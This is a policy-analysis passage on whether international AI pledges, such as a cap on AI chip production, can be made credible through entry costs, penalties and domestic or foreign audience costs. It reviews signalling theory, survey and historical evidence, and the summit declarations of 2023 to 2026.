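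In an illustrative example, cooperation is worth 6 to a reliable state and 2 to an unreliable one. Reneging on a cooperating partner is worth 8 to either, but the institution imposes a penalty of 4, which leaves 4. If B does not cooperate, A gets nothing. A reliable member therefore keeps its word, getting 6 rather than 4, and an unreliable member reneges, getting 4 rather than 2. Before any entry cost, membership with B's cooperation is worth 6 to the reliable type and 4 to the unreliable type.

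| Entry cost | Reliable type's net gain | Unreliable type's net gain | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Both |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | Only the reliable type |
| 7 | −1 | −3 | Neither |

With an entry cost of 5, only a reliable state joins, so whether a state joins shows whether it is reliable. Any cost between 4 and 6 would do the same. Below 4, an unreliable state also joins, because the chance to cheat is worth more to it than the entry cost. Above 6, even a reliable state stays out, and the institution has no members.

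In the first row, both types join for certain only if B already thinks that A is probably reliable. Otherwise B would not cooperate with every member, and the gains in the table would not follow. Suppose B gains 5 if A keeps its word and loses 5 if A reneges, so that B needs at least an even chance that A is reliable to cooperate. If B starts with an estimate of 20%, there is a mixed equilibrium in which reliable states always join, unreliable ones join a quarter of the time, and B cooperates with a member a quarter of the time. Out of 100 states, 20 reliable and 20 unreliable ones would then join, so membership would raise B's estimate from 20% to 50%. Even a small entry cost can therefore make joining informative, but only because B's cooperation is so uncertain that unreliable states expect to break even.

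Martin's model also predicts which states will want a high entry cost. Unreliable states should oppose any entry cost, because it can only hurt them. Reliable states should welcome one when others doubt them and oppose it when others already trust them, because they would then bear the cost for a reputation they already have. This could be useful to watch for at AI summits. An insincere government would prefer not to argue for stricter conditions on signatories when others suspect its motives, although it could safely propose conditions that are sure to fail.

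Some evidence suggests that states use entry costs this way. Martin describes how Mexico reached an agreement to join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1979, decided not to implement it, and had to accept much more demanding terms when it negotiated again in 1985. She and Page Fortna also studied 64 cases from civil wars between 1989 and 1997. They treated consent to peacekeepers as a costly signal because the government has to let foreign troops watch what it does. Their results largely matched the model's predictions about when peacekeepers would come in and when the war would continue. Martin treats the trade evidence as preliminary, and neither example involved limits on a strategic industry.

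### A declaration with no entry cost and no penalty

A non-binding declaration sets both the entry cost and the penalty close to zero. A reliable state then gets 6 from keeping its word and 8 from reneging, so it reneges. B can work this out in advance, so it doesn't cooperate, and the signature changes nothing. Since signing is nearly free, both types may as well sign for the publicity.

The reliable state keeps its word only if the penalty exceeds 2, the difference between 8 and 6, and the unreliable state does so only if the penalty exceeds 6. Most real institutions probably impose penalties between these two thresholds, which is why Martin calls them weak commitments. She cites Brett Ashley Leeds's finding that states break their alliance commitments in about a quarter of the wars that test them.

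Adding an entry fee without a penalty for reneging would not make the declaration a credible signal. Both types would renege and value B's cooperation at 8, so no fee would separate them. With a penalty of 3, a fee between 5 and 6 separates them, and with a penalty of 5, any fee between 3 and 6 does. If a summit required signatories to pay for laboratories or inspectors but did not penalize those that later broke the pledge, the payments would therefore be weaker evidence of commitment than the sums might suggest.

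These results assume that every state would rather cheat than cooperate if there were no penalty. Some governments may think that a race to build more AI chips endangers their own citizens, and would hold back as long as their rivals did. If reneging were worth only 5 to them, they would keep their word even without a penalty, like the hunters who prefer a shared stag to a rabbit each. A declaration could then help such governments coordinate, provided they already largely trusted one another.

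### Applying the four kinds to AI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner sorted possible AI policies into the four kinds in an October 2023 report for CSET. They count public policy statements, votes in international bodies and commitments to test AI models as ways of tying hands. Their examples of sunk costs include licensing and registration rules for algorithms, and large investments in testing facilities. Installment costs include continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers. Reducible costs include investment in interpretable models.

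The scheme is a useful list of possible signals, but some that it classes as costly are costly only under certain conditions. A vote in an international body ties a government's hands only if somebody will punish it for acting against that vote. Otherwise the vote is cheap talk. Companies bear much of the cost of licensing rules, so a government that cares little about those companies could adopt the rules without much commitment. An AI developer that invests in interpretable models may recover the money through sales to cautious customers, whether or not it is sincere about safety.

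Accounting for chips in data centers is the closest of CSET's examples to an output cap, since both depend on counting chips. A government that built and ran such a system would pay for part of what a treaty would need. But it could want the data for other reasons, such as enforcing export controls, so observers would have to ask whether a government unwilling to commit would build the same system.

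CSET's case studies cover military AI, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", and private companies' decisions about releasing language models. The second shows that a cost to the sender doesn't always make a signal more believable. When the United States promotes democratic values in AI, it risks a breach with partners who don't share those values, and charges of hypocrisy, whether or not it is sincere. CSET also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that matching words and actions from governments and companies can be a powerful signal. With a chip cap, for example, a minister's promise would carry more weight if the country's chipmakers were visibly planning for it.

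### Growing gains and changing governments

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. This is a harder problem than a chip cap, but Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that would also affect a treaty on chips.

They call the first the power shift problem. A signal may show what a government wants now, or give it an incentive that is large now, but the commitment has to hold after AI has changed what the government can gain. Martin's model shows how this could undo a treaty. Suppose the gain from reneging rises from 8 to 11 because each extra chip has become more valuable, while everything else stays the same. After the penalty of 4, reneging is worth 7, which is more than the 6 from cooperating, so the reliable state now cheats as well. The penalty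 would have to rise above 5 to stop it. With the penalty still at 4, the two types behave alike once the gain from reneging exceeds 10, and the entry cost no longer separates them.

This happens only if the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from mutual restraint. A government that becomes more afraid of AI as the technology becomes more capable might value restraint more, and then the treaty would get stronger over time. But Yoder argues that states gaining power have an incentive to cooperate while they are weak, to avoid provoking others, and that they face fewer constraints later. A government whose chip industry is small today may find a cap easy to accept, then resent it once its factories could exceed the cap.

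Patell and Guest think sunk costs are poorly suited to this task, because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm and would willingly bear the same costs. They think installment costs fail for the same reason. Tied hands could work in principle, but the penalty would have to exceed the gains from exploiting a decisive lead, and a state with that much power might not care what others thought of it. They regard reducible costs as among the more promising options, for example resources that the United States would place in escrow and forfeit if it broke its word. Such a deposit doesn't rely on voters or allies to punish a breach, but it might have to be enormous, and governments have little experience with anything similar.

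The stakes in a chip treaty would probably be lower, at least at first, so a penalty or deposit of a feasible size would be more likely to work. The treaty could also raise the deposit as chips became more valuable, but a government would have to agree to the increases before it knew how tempting cheating would become.

The second difficulty is the type shift problem. Most signaling models assume that a sender's type is fixed, but governments change and so do the people in them. The rival in the earlier example needs at least an even chance that the other state is reliable. Suppose an entry cost of 5 has proved that the present government is reliable, but that each year there is a 15% chance that an unreliable government permanently replaces it. The chance that a reliable government is still in office is about 52% after four years and 44% after five, so by the fifth year the rival should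 stop relying on the signal, even though it was perfectly informative when it was sent.

Yoder reports that Fearon doubted leaders could tie their hands effectively over long periods, because leaders and circumstances change, and thought sunk costs might be the only feasible signal for long-term strategy. Patell and Guest reject sunk costs for reassurance, so together the two analyses seem to leave very little support for a long-lived promise of restraint. They disagree less than this implies, since Fearon was thinking mainly of states that wanted to appear determined, and a determined state has more reason to accept sunk costs. Still, Fearon's concern about changing leaders suggests that the penalty for breaking a promise should fall on the state and not only on the leader who made it. A new government would inherit a forfeitable deposit, but it might feel no embarrassment about dropping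 its predecessor's pledge.

Installment costs may also be more useful here than Patell and Guest's analysis implies. A payment made in 2026 is weak evidence about the government of 2031. That government could stop paying, so its own payments are better evidence of its intentions. Patell and Guest similarly suggest that regular diplomatic contact renews a state's reassurances and so gives some evidence that its aims have not changed. The AI summits give each new government a chance to repeat its predecessor's pledge, but a government with quite different intentions could repeat it without giving anything up.

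## Audience costs and who would punish a broken AI pledge

A promise constrains a government only if somebody would punish the government for breaking it. A treaty can specify a penalty and a body to impose it, but a summit declaration usually specifies neither, so any penalty has to come from the voters, party elites or other states that heard the promise. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. Most of the evidence for audience costs concerns threats of war, so it is unclear how much of it applies to a promise to make fewer AI chips.

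### Fearon's argument

Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a public contest in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. In the model, a leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the crisis goes on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader would lose 2 units by giving up a disputed territory at once and 6 by going to war, and so would rather give way than fight. Each week of public threats adds 1 to the loss from giving way. After five weeks that loss is 7, and the leader prefers war. An opponent who understands this will stop expecting the leader to concede and may offer a concession instead. A leader who would never fight has reason to stay quiet, since threats would only make the eventual retreat worse. The opponent can therefore learn something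 from how far a leader has taken the threats.

The audience-cost argument depends on four premises. The public must notice that the leader has backed down. It must think worse of the leader than it would have if the leader had conceded without making a threat. The leader must care what the public thinks. The foreign government must know all this, or the threat will not change its behavior.

If a government promises to keep a chip cap and then exceeds it, the audience cost is the extra disapproval it attracts compared with making the same number of chips after promising nothing. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) points out that Fearon separated the loss from conceding from the additional penalties that build up during a crisis. Voters' anger about losing territory is therefore not itself an audience cost, because they would have been angry anyway.

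Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, lists further assumptions in Fearon's model. The cost must be able to grow until the leader prefers war to conceding. The leader must have no other way to pressure the opponent, and the threat must not make it harder for the opponent to give way. Slantchev also notes that Fearon assumed audiences would punish a retreat without modeling why. Later theorists had difficulty building models in which self-interested voters, opposition parties and leaders produce that punishment.

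In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and observable military power has no direct effect once the crisis begins. Fearon suggested that democracies should therefore signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states. Slantchev stresses that the model does not establish any link between democracy and audience costs, and Fearon called such a link a plausible working hypothesis.

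### What voters do when a leader backs down

Audience costs are hard to observe directly. If they are large, leaders will avoid making threats they might have to abandon, and the public will rarely have anything to punish.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, measured audience costs with experiments in surveys of Americans. Participants read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, the president threatened to push the invaders out and then sent no troops. The United States did nothing in either version, so the threat accounted for any difference in approval. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. This audience cost rose with the level of escalation and appeared throughout the population, especially among politically active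 citizens, who have the most influence on policy. Participants who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility and general incompetence.

Snyder and Borghard doubt that this result carries over to real politics. A survey tells every participant about the broken threat, but news coverage may not reach every voter. This concern is stronger for a paragraph in an AI declaration, which few voters will have heard of. Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, adds that Tomz did not compare the cost of backing down with the cost of going to war. A leader might accept a 16-point loss if carrying out the threat would cost more. For a chip cap, the government would weigh the loss from breaking its promise against the investment and jobs it gives up by keeping it.

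Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, found a flaw in standard audience-cost experiments. These compare a president who stays out of a conflict with one who both threatens force and fails to follow through. *Audience costs*, a set of course notes, calls such a treatment "double-barreled". When Kertzer and Brutger separated the two actions, they found that some people punish the president for threatening force in the first place, which they call a belligerence cost. They concluded that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the reasons for punishment vary with the leader's constituency.

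A promise to limit chip production would presumably have its own kind of belligerence cost, because some voters would dislike the promise itself for giving something away to foreign rivals. Those voters might be pleased when the government dropped it.

*Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Nomikos 2019) describes experiments by Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis that cast further doubt on the usual explanation that Americans punish bluffing because it harms their country's reputation. Participants also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, whose bluffs would not harm America's reputation. Perceived incompetence, meaning a perceived inability to achieve the outcome the audience wants or expects, caused a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did.

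These findings have mixed implications for AI pledges. If people dislike inconsistency in any politician, they might also dislike a broken promise about chips, even though no war is involved. But if voters mainly judge results, a government could exceed a cap and lose very little support if its AI industry flourished. It would lose more if the breach led to an accident or provoked a rival into a race.

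### The historical record

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any, even though they chose cases that should have suited the theory. One was the Suez crisis of 1956, in which Britain and France gave Egypt a clear ultimatum over the canal, attacked, and withdrew within days under American financial pressure.

British voters did not punish Prime Minister Anthony Eden for stopping the Suez operation in 1956. At the start of November, 44% thought military action was wrong and 37% approved of it. After the cease-fire, 53% agreed with how Eden had handled the situation. He resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, and the Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. Labour had attacked the use of force since Eden issued the ultimatum, and did not complain that he had failed to carry out the ultimatum.

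President Carter suffered politically in the Iran hostage crisis, but Snyder and Borghard think voters were punishing weakness and incompetence in general. By January 1980, months before he threatened military action in April, 58% of Americans thought Carter should have taken stronger action. They would probably have been unhappy whatever he had said. Snyder and Borghard found that publics generally care about national honor whether or not a leader has made an explicit threat.

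Defenders of the theory reply that leaders only make threats they expect to succeed, so the strongest audience costs never appear in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats, and historians can study the consequences. This answer is only partly convincing, because the leaders who break their word may mostly be those who expected voters to forgive them.

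*Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis*, a 2012 article by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, examined crises between great powers, at least one of them a democracy, that ended without war. He concluded that democratic leaders avoid locking themselves in with public commitments, and that their opponents largely ignore such commitments. Slantchev replies that these conclusions are hard to reconcile, because leaders have no reason to avoid commitments that do not bind them, and opponents would be foolish to ignore commitments that do.

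Slantchev also finds support for audience costs in Trachtenberg's own cases. During the 1911 crisis over Morocco, Germany's foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, aroused nationalist feeling with threats, and the German government then suffered heavily for accepting what the public saw as a humiliating defeat. But McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War*, find little sign that Presidents Kennedy and Nixon felt bound by their strong public support for South Vietnam. Richard Betts, one of the contributors, was only "half convinced" that the two presidents were ready to accept defeat.

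Both camps broadly agree that leaders prefer to keep their options open. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises that found no threat that committed a previously uncommitted leader. Governments warned of "grave consequences" without giving details. Baum (2004) argues in *Going Private* that American presidents often keep foreign policy out of public view when the strategic stakes are fairly modest, even though they could gain credibility from publicity.

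### Governments that do not face voters

A chip cap would probably need to reassure governments about China, whose leaders don't face competitive national elections but may still face audience costs. Weeks (2008) argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that most authoritarian leaders depend on elites who can remove them. Soviet officials removed Khrushchev in 1964, and Argentina's military junta ousted three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983.

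Weeks sets three conditions for audience costs. A domestic group must be able and willing to act together against the leader, it must disapprove of backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable. Removing a leader resembles the stag hunt, since nobody wants to be the only plotter. In regimes Weeks calls personalist, the leader controls the security services and senior appointments and can use that control to keep potential plotters apart.

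To test the idea, Weeks examined 1,582 disputes since the Second World War in which one state threatened or used force against another. If a threat is credible, the target should be less likely to respond with military action. With other factors held constant, targets had about a 27% chance of responding militarily to democracies and almost the same chance for single-party states. The figure was 37% for military regimes, 44% for new democracies and 48% for personalist regimes. Weeks concluded that democracies have no significant signaling advantage over most autocracies.

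The evidence is indirect, since a target may hold back for reasons unrelated to the other leader's domestic position. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates audience costs for each country separately, without assuming that democracy is a good proxy for them. It finds that a free press and the rules for appointing and removing leaders also matter.

By Weeks's argument, the audience costs of a broken promise in China would depend on whether senior officials could remove the leader and would want to. The disputes in the data end in 1999, so they don't settle how accountable Xi Jinping is to the rest of the leadership. Weeks also warns that the preferences of authoritarian elites are poorly understood, and leaves the credibility of treaty promises to future research. Elites who would punish a leader for a humiliating military retreat might not object to building more chips than a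 pledge allowed.

### From threats to promises

Snyder and Borghard studied only threats, and they note that theorists generally treat promises differently. A leader who abandons a threat looks weak, while one who breaks a promise of restraint may look tough. Voters who dislike inconsistency for its own sake would probably punish both leaders.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, compared threats and promises directly in survey experiments. In some versions, the president threatened to intervene in a conflict and then stayed out. In others, the president promised to stay out and then went in. The president lost support in both cases, but lost more by abandoning the threat, partly because the public treated new information differently in the two cases. This is some evidence that promises of restraint create audience costs, though smaller ones. But the promise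 in the experiments concerned war, where voters may fear casualties, and breaking a promise to hold down chip output would not raise that fear.

Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies*, used trade restrictions and international agreements to study whether people care more about consistency or about the policy itself. People with no opinion on trade reacted when they learned that their leader had broken an agreement, but those who already supported or opposed trade restrictions reacted little.

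If attitudes to chip limits work the same way, the loss of support could be small. Suppose 30% of voters have no opinion on chip output, and a broken pledge raises disapproval among them by the 16 points Tomz found for empty threats. Overall disapproval would rise by about 5 points, even if every voter heard about the broken pledge.

Many people would not hear about a broken AI pledge. *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* defines the audience as those who can punish a government and are paying attention to the issue. For a low-profile issue, that means interest groups and the most attentive citizens, and the general public joins in only as the issue's profile rises. Together with Chaudoin's result, this means that the people most likely to notice a breach already have firm views on chips and will mostly judge the policy itself. Those who might punish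 a government for breaking its word are the least likely to notice. A government would therefore risk the most punishment if a breach became front-page news.

Tingley and Tomz studied the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, a treaty with no strong enforcement. It resembles a declaration in that it does not legally oblige countries to meet the emissions targets they set for themselves. In their survey experiments, criticism from foreign countries made Americans more supportive of complying. The criticism worked better against a government that had partly complied than against one that had done nothing or had fully complied. Governments could weaken the effect by defending themselves, and Democrats responded to the criticism more than Republicans did.

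This is probably the most encouraging of these results for an AI declaration, because it suggests public criticism can make a promise matter even when nobody can enforce it. However, climate change had been a prominent political issue in the United States for decades, with organized groups and a party that broadly wanted action. It also matters who receives the promise. Patell and Guest question whether a US president would lose support at home for breaking a promise to a rival country, especially when Americans seemed to gain from the breach. A chip cap agreed with China could easily be such a promise.

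### What a declaration needs before it can tie hands

The evidence suggests four conditions that a declaration must meet before breaking it would cost a government much at home.

Voters and journalists need to be able to tell when a government has broken its pledge. If they can't, a government that cheats may escape punishment, and an honest one may be accused of cheating. A penalty that falls equally on both does not help anyone judging the pledge tell the two governments apart.

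A government faces domestic audience costs for breaking an AI pledge only if some organized domestic group wants that particular promise kept and can hurt the government, for example through votes, donations or strikes. Chaudoin's results suggest that general approval of keeping promises is not enough.

Most people will learn of a breach only if somebody influential publicizes it. In *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, Slantchev (2006) models citizens who learn about the quality of a policy from politicians, who may have reason to mislead them, and from media that can be inaccurate or biased. In *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, Potter and Baum (2010) argue that audience costs implicitly require a free press, since otherwise the public has no reliable way to learn about foreign policy failures. But an opposition party will raise a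 breach only if it expects to gain. At Suez, Labour had opposed the war, so it had no reason to complain when Eden stopped it.

Audience costs depend partly on whether a leader has an easy excuse for backing down. Snyder and Borghard list several excuses that governments use when they abandon threats. A leader can say that the threat did not cover the opponent's action, that concessions on another issue have made the threat unnecessary, or that the government will act later. They also cite experiments by Levendusky and Horowitz in which audience costs "shrink dramatically" when a president can point to new information. The excuse may also be true. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua when it realized that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there.

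In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments resolved to "work together in an inclusive manner" to ensure that AI is human-centric, trustworthy, responsible and safe. It is hard to imagine an event that would clearly break this promise. A government that attends a few meetings is working with others, and "inclusive" has no agreed threshold. If the government stopped attending, AI safety organizations might object, but an opposition party would struggle to turn that into a scandal, and the government could say it was cooperating in another forum. The promise therefore fails at least two of the conditions, and a leader could sign it with little fear of punishment at home.

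A breach would be easier to detect if the pledge set a number, such as "Factories on our territory will make no more than two million AI chips in 2028." If inspectors or companies published production figures, anyone could compare them with the limit. The government would still have to define an AI chip, or manufacturers could change a design slightly and claim that it no longer counts.

Domestic groups and the opposition are less likely to punish a breach of the numerical pledge. In a country whose economy depends on chips, manufacturers and their workers would mostly welcome a breach. The opposition might find it easier to attack the government for keeping the cap than for breaking it, especially if a rival's factories were growing. The audience cost would then be small, and voters might even punish compliance. A strong movement against dangerous AI could change this, so the same pledge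 could constrain some governments more than others.

A government that broke its pledge could also make excuses, saying that a rival had exceeded its own limit, that hospitals needed the chips, or that national security required them. It could remove some of these excuses in advance by listing the permitted exceptions and the evidence needed to claim them.

Each condition makes punishment less likely, because failure at any stage can prevent it. The table shows invented chances of passing each stage, given a broken pledge and success at every earlier stage.

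| Stage | Bletchley sentence | Numerical pledge |
|---|---|---|
| People recognize the breach | 5% | 90% |
| An organized group protests | 50% | 80% |
| The opposition takes it up | 20% | 50% |
| The public rejects the excuse | 20% | 50% |
| **The government pays the cost** | **0.1%** | **18%** |

In the earlier chip example, an insincere government gained 9 by being believed and then cheating, so a certain fine of 10 was enough to deter it. With an 18% chance of punishment, the audience cost would have to exceed 50. For the Bletchley sentence, it would have to exceed 9,000, which no plausible electoral loss would match. If the numerical pledge came with published production counts and agreed exceptions, the chance of recognition would rise to 100% and the chance that an excuse fails would rise to 80%, so the required audience cost would fall to about 28. Careful drafting therefore helps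 a good deal, but in this example the audience cost would still have to be almost three times the certain fine.

### Foreign audiences

Other governments are a separate audience, with different interests and ways of punishing a breach. Their own officials can monitor for one, so they don't need an opposition party to point it out. Unlike domestic voters, they may also be directly harmed by it. A government that restrained its own factories in return for a promise has a strong reason to object when the promise is broken.

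Foreign governments can also punish a broken pledge in ways voters cannot. A country that fabricates advanced chips needs Dutch lithography machines and Japanese materials, so those suppliers could slow deliveries if it exceeded its cap. But the suppliers would lose sales, and each government might prefer that another country's suppliers lose them. Because few countries are in the supply chain, they could more easily agree on a response, though any one country's refusal would also weaken it more.

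Some of this punishment would happen without any pledge, since a rival would probably respond to a surge in chip production by increasing its own output. Only the additional response to the broken promise counts as an audience cost. A declaration could still increase that response by setting a common numerical limit, so that governments don't each have to decide how many chips are too many. They could then all see the same breach and expect the others to see it, much as elites can act against a leader more easily when each expects the rest to join in.

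Patell and Guest point out that states usually hold each other accountable through repeated dealings, which works only while other states can still respond. A decisive lead in AI could end their ability to do so. A chip cap would be most vulnerable if chips beyond the cap could produce that lead before anyone reacted. Other states should still be able to respond as long as chipmakers depend on foreign suppliers, so foreign audience costs are probably better suited to enforcing a chip cap early on than after one country has pulled far ahead.

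Foreign criticism can also work through voters at home, as in the Paris experiments, where criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. An AI pledge might therefore benefit from having many governments ready to criticize a breach, even if most of them make no chips and could not impose a material penalty.

Audience costs at home reassure foreign governments only if those governments know about them. Snyder and Borghard argue that leaders often see an opponent as more united than it is and overlook the domestic pressures on it. During the Suez crisis, the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, did pay attention to British politics, but he was impressed by film of a large antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square. This fits an alternative theory by the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, in which the domestic opposition's stance makes a government's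 threats more or less believable.

A foreign government assessing a promise to cap chip production could look at the main opposition party's position. If the opposition publicly supports the cap, it is more likely to attack the government for breaking it, and the pledge is more likely to survive a change of government. If the opposition campaigns against the cap, the foreign government should expect little domestic punishment for a breach and doubt that the promise will last beyond the next election.

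## What the AI declarations of 2023 to 2026 cost those who signed them

Governments issued seven prominent declarations on advanced AI between November 2023 and November 2026. Signing any of them cost little, but some cost slightly more than others, and those differences help an observer decide which signatures to take seriously.

Several of the lists stayed open after the launch, so the number of signatories depends on the date of the count. The table omits the Bridgetown Call of 23 November 2026 because news reports on it name no signatories.

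| Declaration | Countries on the list, with date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 and the EU, 1 November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 and the EU, 22 May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement | About 60, 11 February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration | 86, 21 February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
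| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 and the European Commission, 21 September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9, 10 November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Two of these texts come from Paris. The statement came from the February 2025 summit, and the Paris Call from a separate meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted 21 months later.

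### Bletchley and Seoul

At Bletchley, governments warned that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, but the warning committed them to nothing. In the most demanding passage, they promised to build risk-based policies in their own countries, with evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. Computer Weekly noted that the same passage lets national approaches differ according to each country's circumstances and laws. A government could therefore keep the promise with almost any policy, including one it already had.

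Signing the Bletchley Declaration cost a government a minister's trip to Buckinghamshire. Britain paid much more, since it hosted the summit and founded an AI safety institute to test models, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. Running an institute is an installment cost, but a government could sign the declaration without founding one. An installment cost can also continue while its purpose changes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

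The Seoul summit produced two government texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. In the version the UK government published, they praise the summits as a forum and look forward to the next one in France. Ministers from a larger group endorsed a longer statement the next day. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not endorse it.

The ministers' statement contained the more demanding promise. They said they would work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and would have proposals ready for the French summit. The task had a deadline, so anyone could check whether governments had done it.

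The governments that promised in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds largely did not do so. The statement from the French summit contained no thresholds. When the Paris Call appeared in November 2026, two and a half years after Seoul, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that there were still no shared risk limits. The Seoul promise could have tied governments' hands a little, because a failure to keep it was visible, but there is little sign that any government was penalised for this, at home or abroad.

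### Paris and New Delhi

People from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and about 60 countries endorsed the statement. Its most demanding language commits them to priorities such as making AI open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy, but sets no number, deadline or penalty. The statement covers only civil uses of AI and affirms that countries must have ownership of their "transition strategies", which leaves each government to decide what to do.

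In Paris, some governments, foundations and companies pledged $400 million to Current AI, a new fund for AI in the public interest. But a government could endorse the summit statement without contributing, so the pledges are evidence only of the donors' commitment.

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A British spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on the harder questions of national security. A government could have given the British explanation whether or not it was willing to accept limits. The American refusal is more informative because Vance objected to regulation itself. The United States also refused to sign even though its negotiators had reportedly already got existential risk removed from the draft.

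A year later, the United States signed in New Delhi, as did China. *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*, an AFP report in the Daily Tribune, put the total at 86 countries. According to the report, the declaration included several voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments to regulate AI, and critics called it too generic to protect the public.

The American signature is the best evidence that the New Delhi declaration required little of its signatories. Seven months later, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Even a government that objects to international limits therefore found nothing in the declaration to keep it from signing.

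The size of the list also limits what a signature can show. Suppose that only 20 governments would accept a cap on chip output. Even if all 20 signed in New Delhi, a signatory picked at random from the 86 would have only about a 23% chance of being willing. Under the same assumption, all the signatories of the 20-country list of September 2026 could be willing, though the list's size does not show that they are.

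### The three calls of autumn 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly. Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their time. Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, notes that a UN scientific panel warned the same day that safeguards were "unravelling". That summer, AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test.

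Leaders had reason to talk about AI during the high-level week whether or not they intended to act on it. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 of them raised concerns about AI that week, compared with three in 2017. When nearly every leader mentions a risk, mentioning it doesn't distinguish one from another, though signing a particular text still might.

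*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carries the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. In its most demanding sentence, they call on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. No earlier summit text came as close to proposing the institutions a binding limit would need. But the leaders ask members only to explore the idea, so a government could satisfy the call by holding one meeting about such an institution and then dropping it.

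The leaders also call for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model. They address this to companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory by law. Any of the 20 could have promised to introduce such a law in its own parliament, but the text contains no such promise.

Eight of the 20 countries are EU members and already have binding rules on AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. These governments would probably gain if others adopted similar rules, since firms in their markets would no longer face stricter demands than firms elsewhere. This makes their endorsement credible, but the endorsement adds little to what the AI Act had already shown. The Act is much better evidence that they are willing to accept binding rules on AI, though it does not limit how many chips anyone may make.

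The burden of the September call for testing would fall mostly on companies based outside the countries that joined it, which made it easier to join. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries on 22 September and listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent. Nearly all the leading developers are based in those six countries.

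France's absence from the September call shows how easy it is to read too much into a missing signature. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned the absence in its headline, yet seven weeks later Macron hosted the Paris Call, which credits the September text with helping to lay the groundwork. Macron may simply have preferred to lead his own initiative. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the week of the September call that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming G20 presidency, and Britain joined the Paris Call in November.

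The Paris Call list grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had signed the September call. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The number of countries may be lower than 18, because he was counting people and two of the September signatures came from Finland.

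The most demanding general sentence in the Paris Call commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". National authorities decide what those standards are, so a government that set none would have nothing to comply with.

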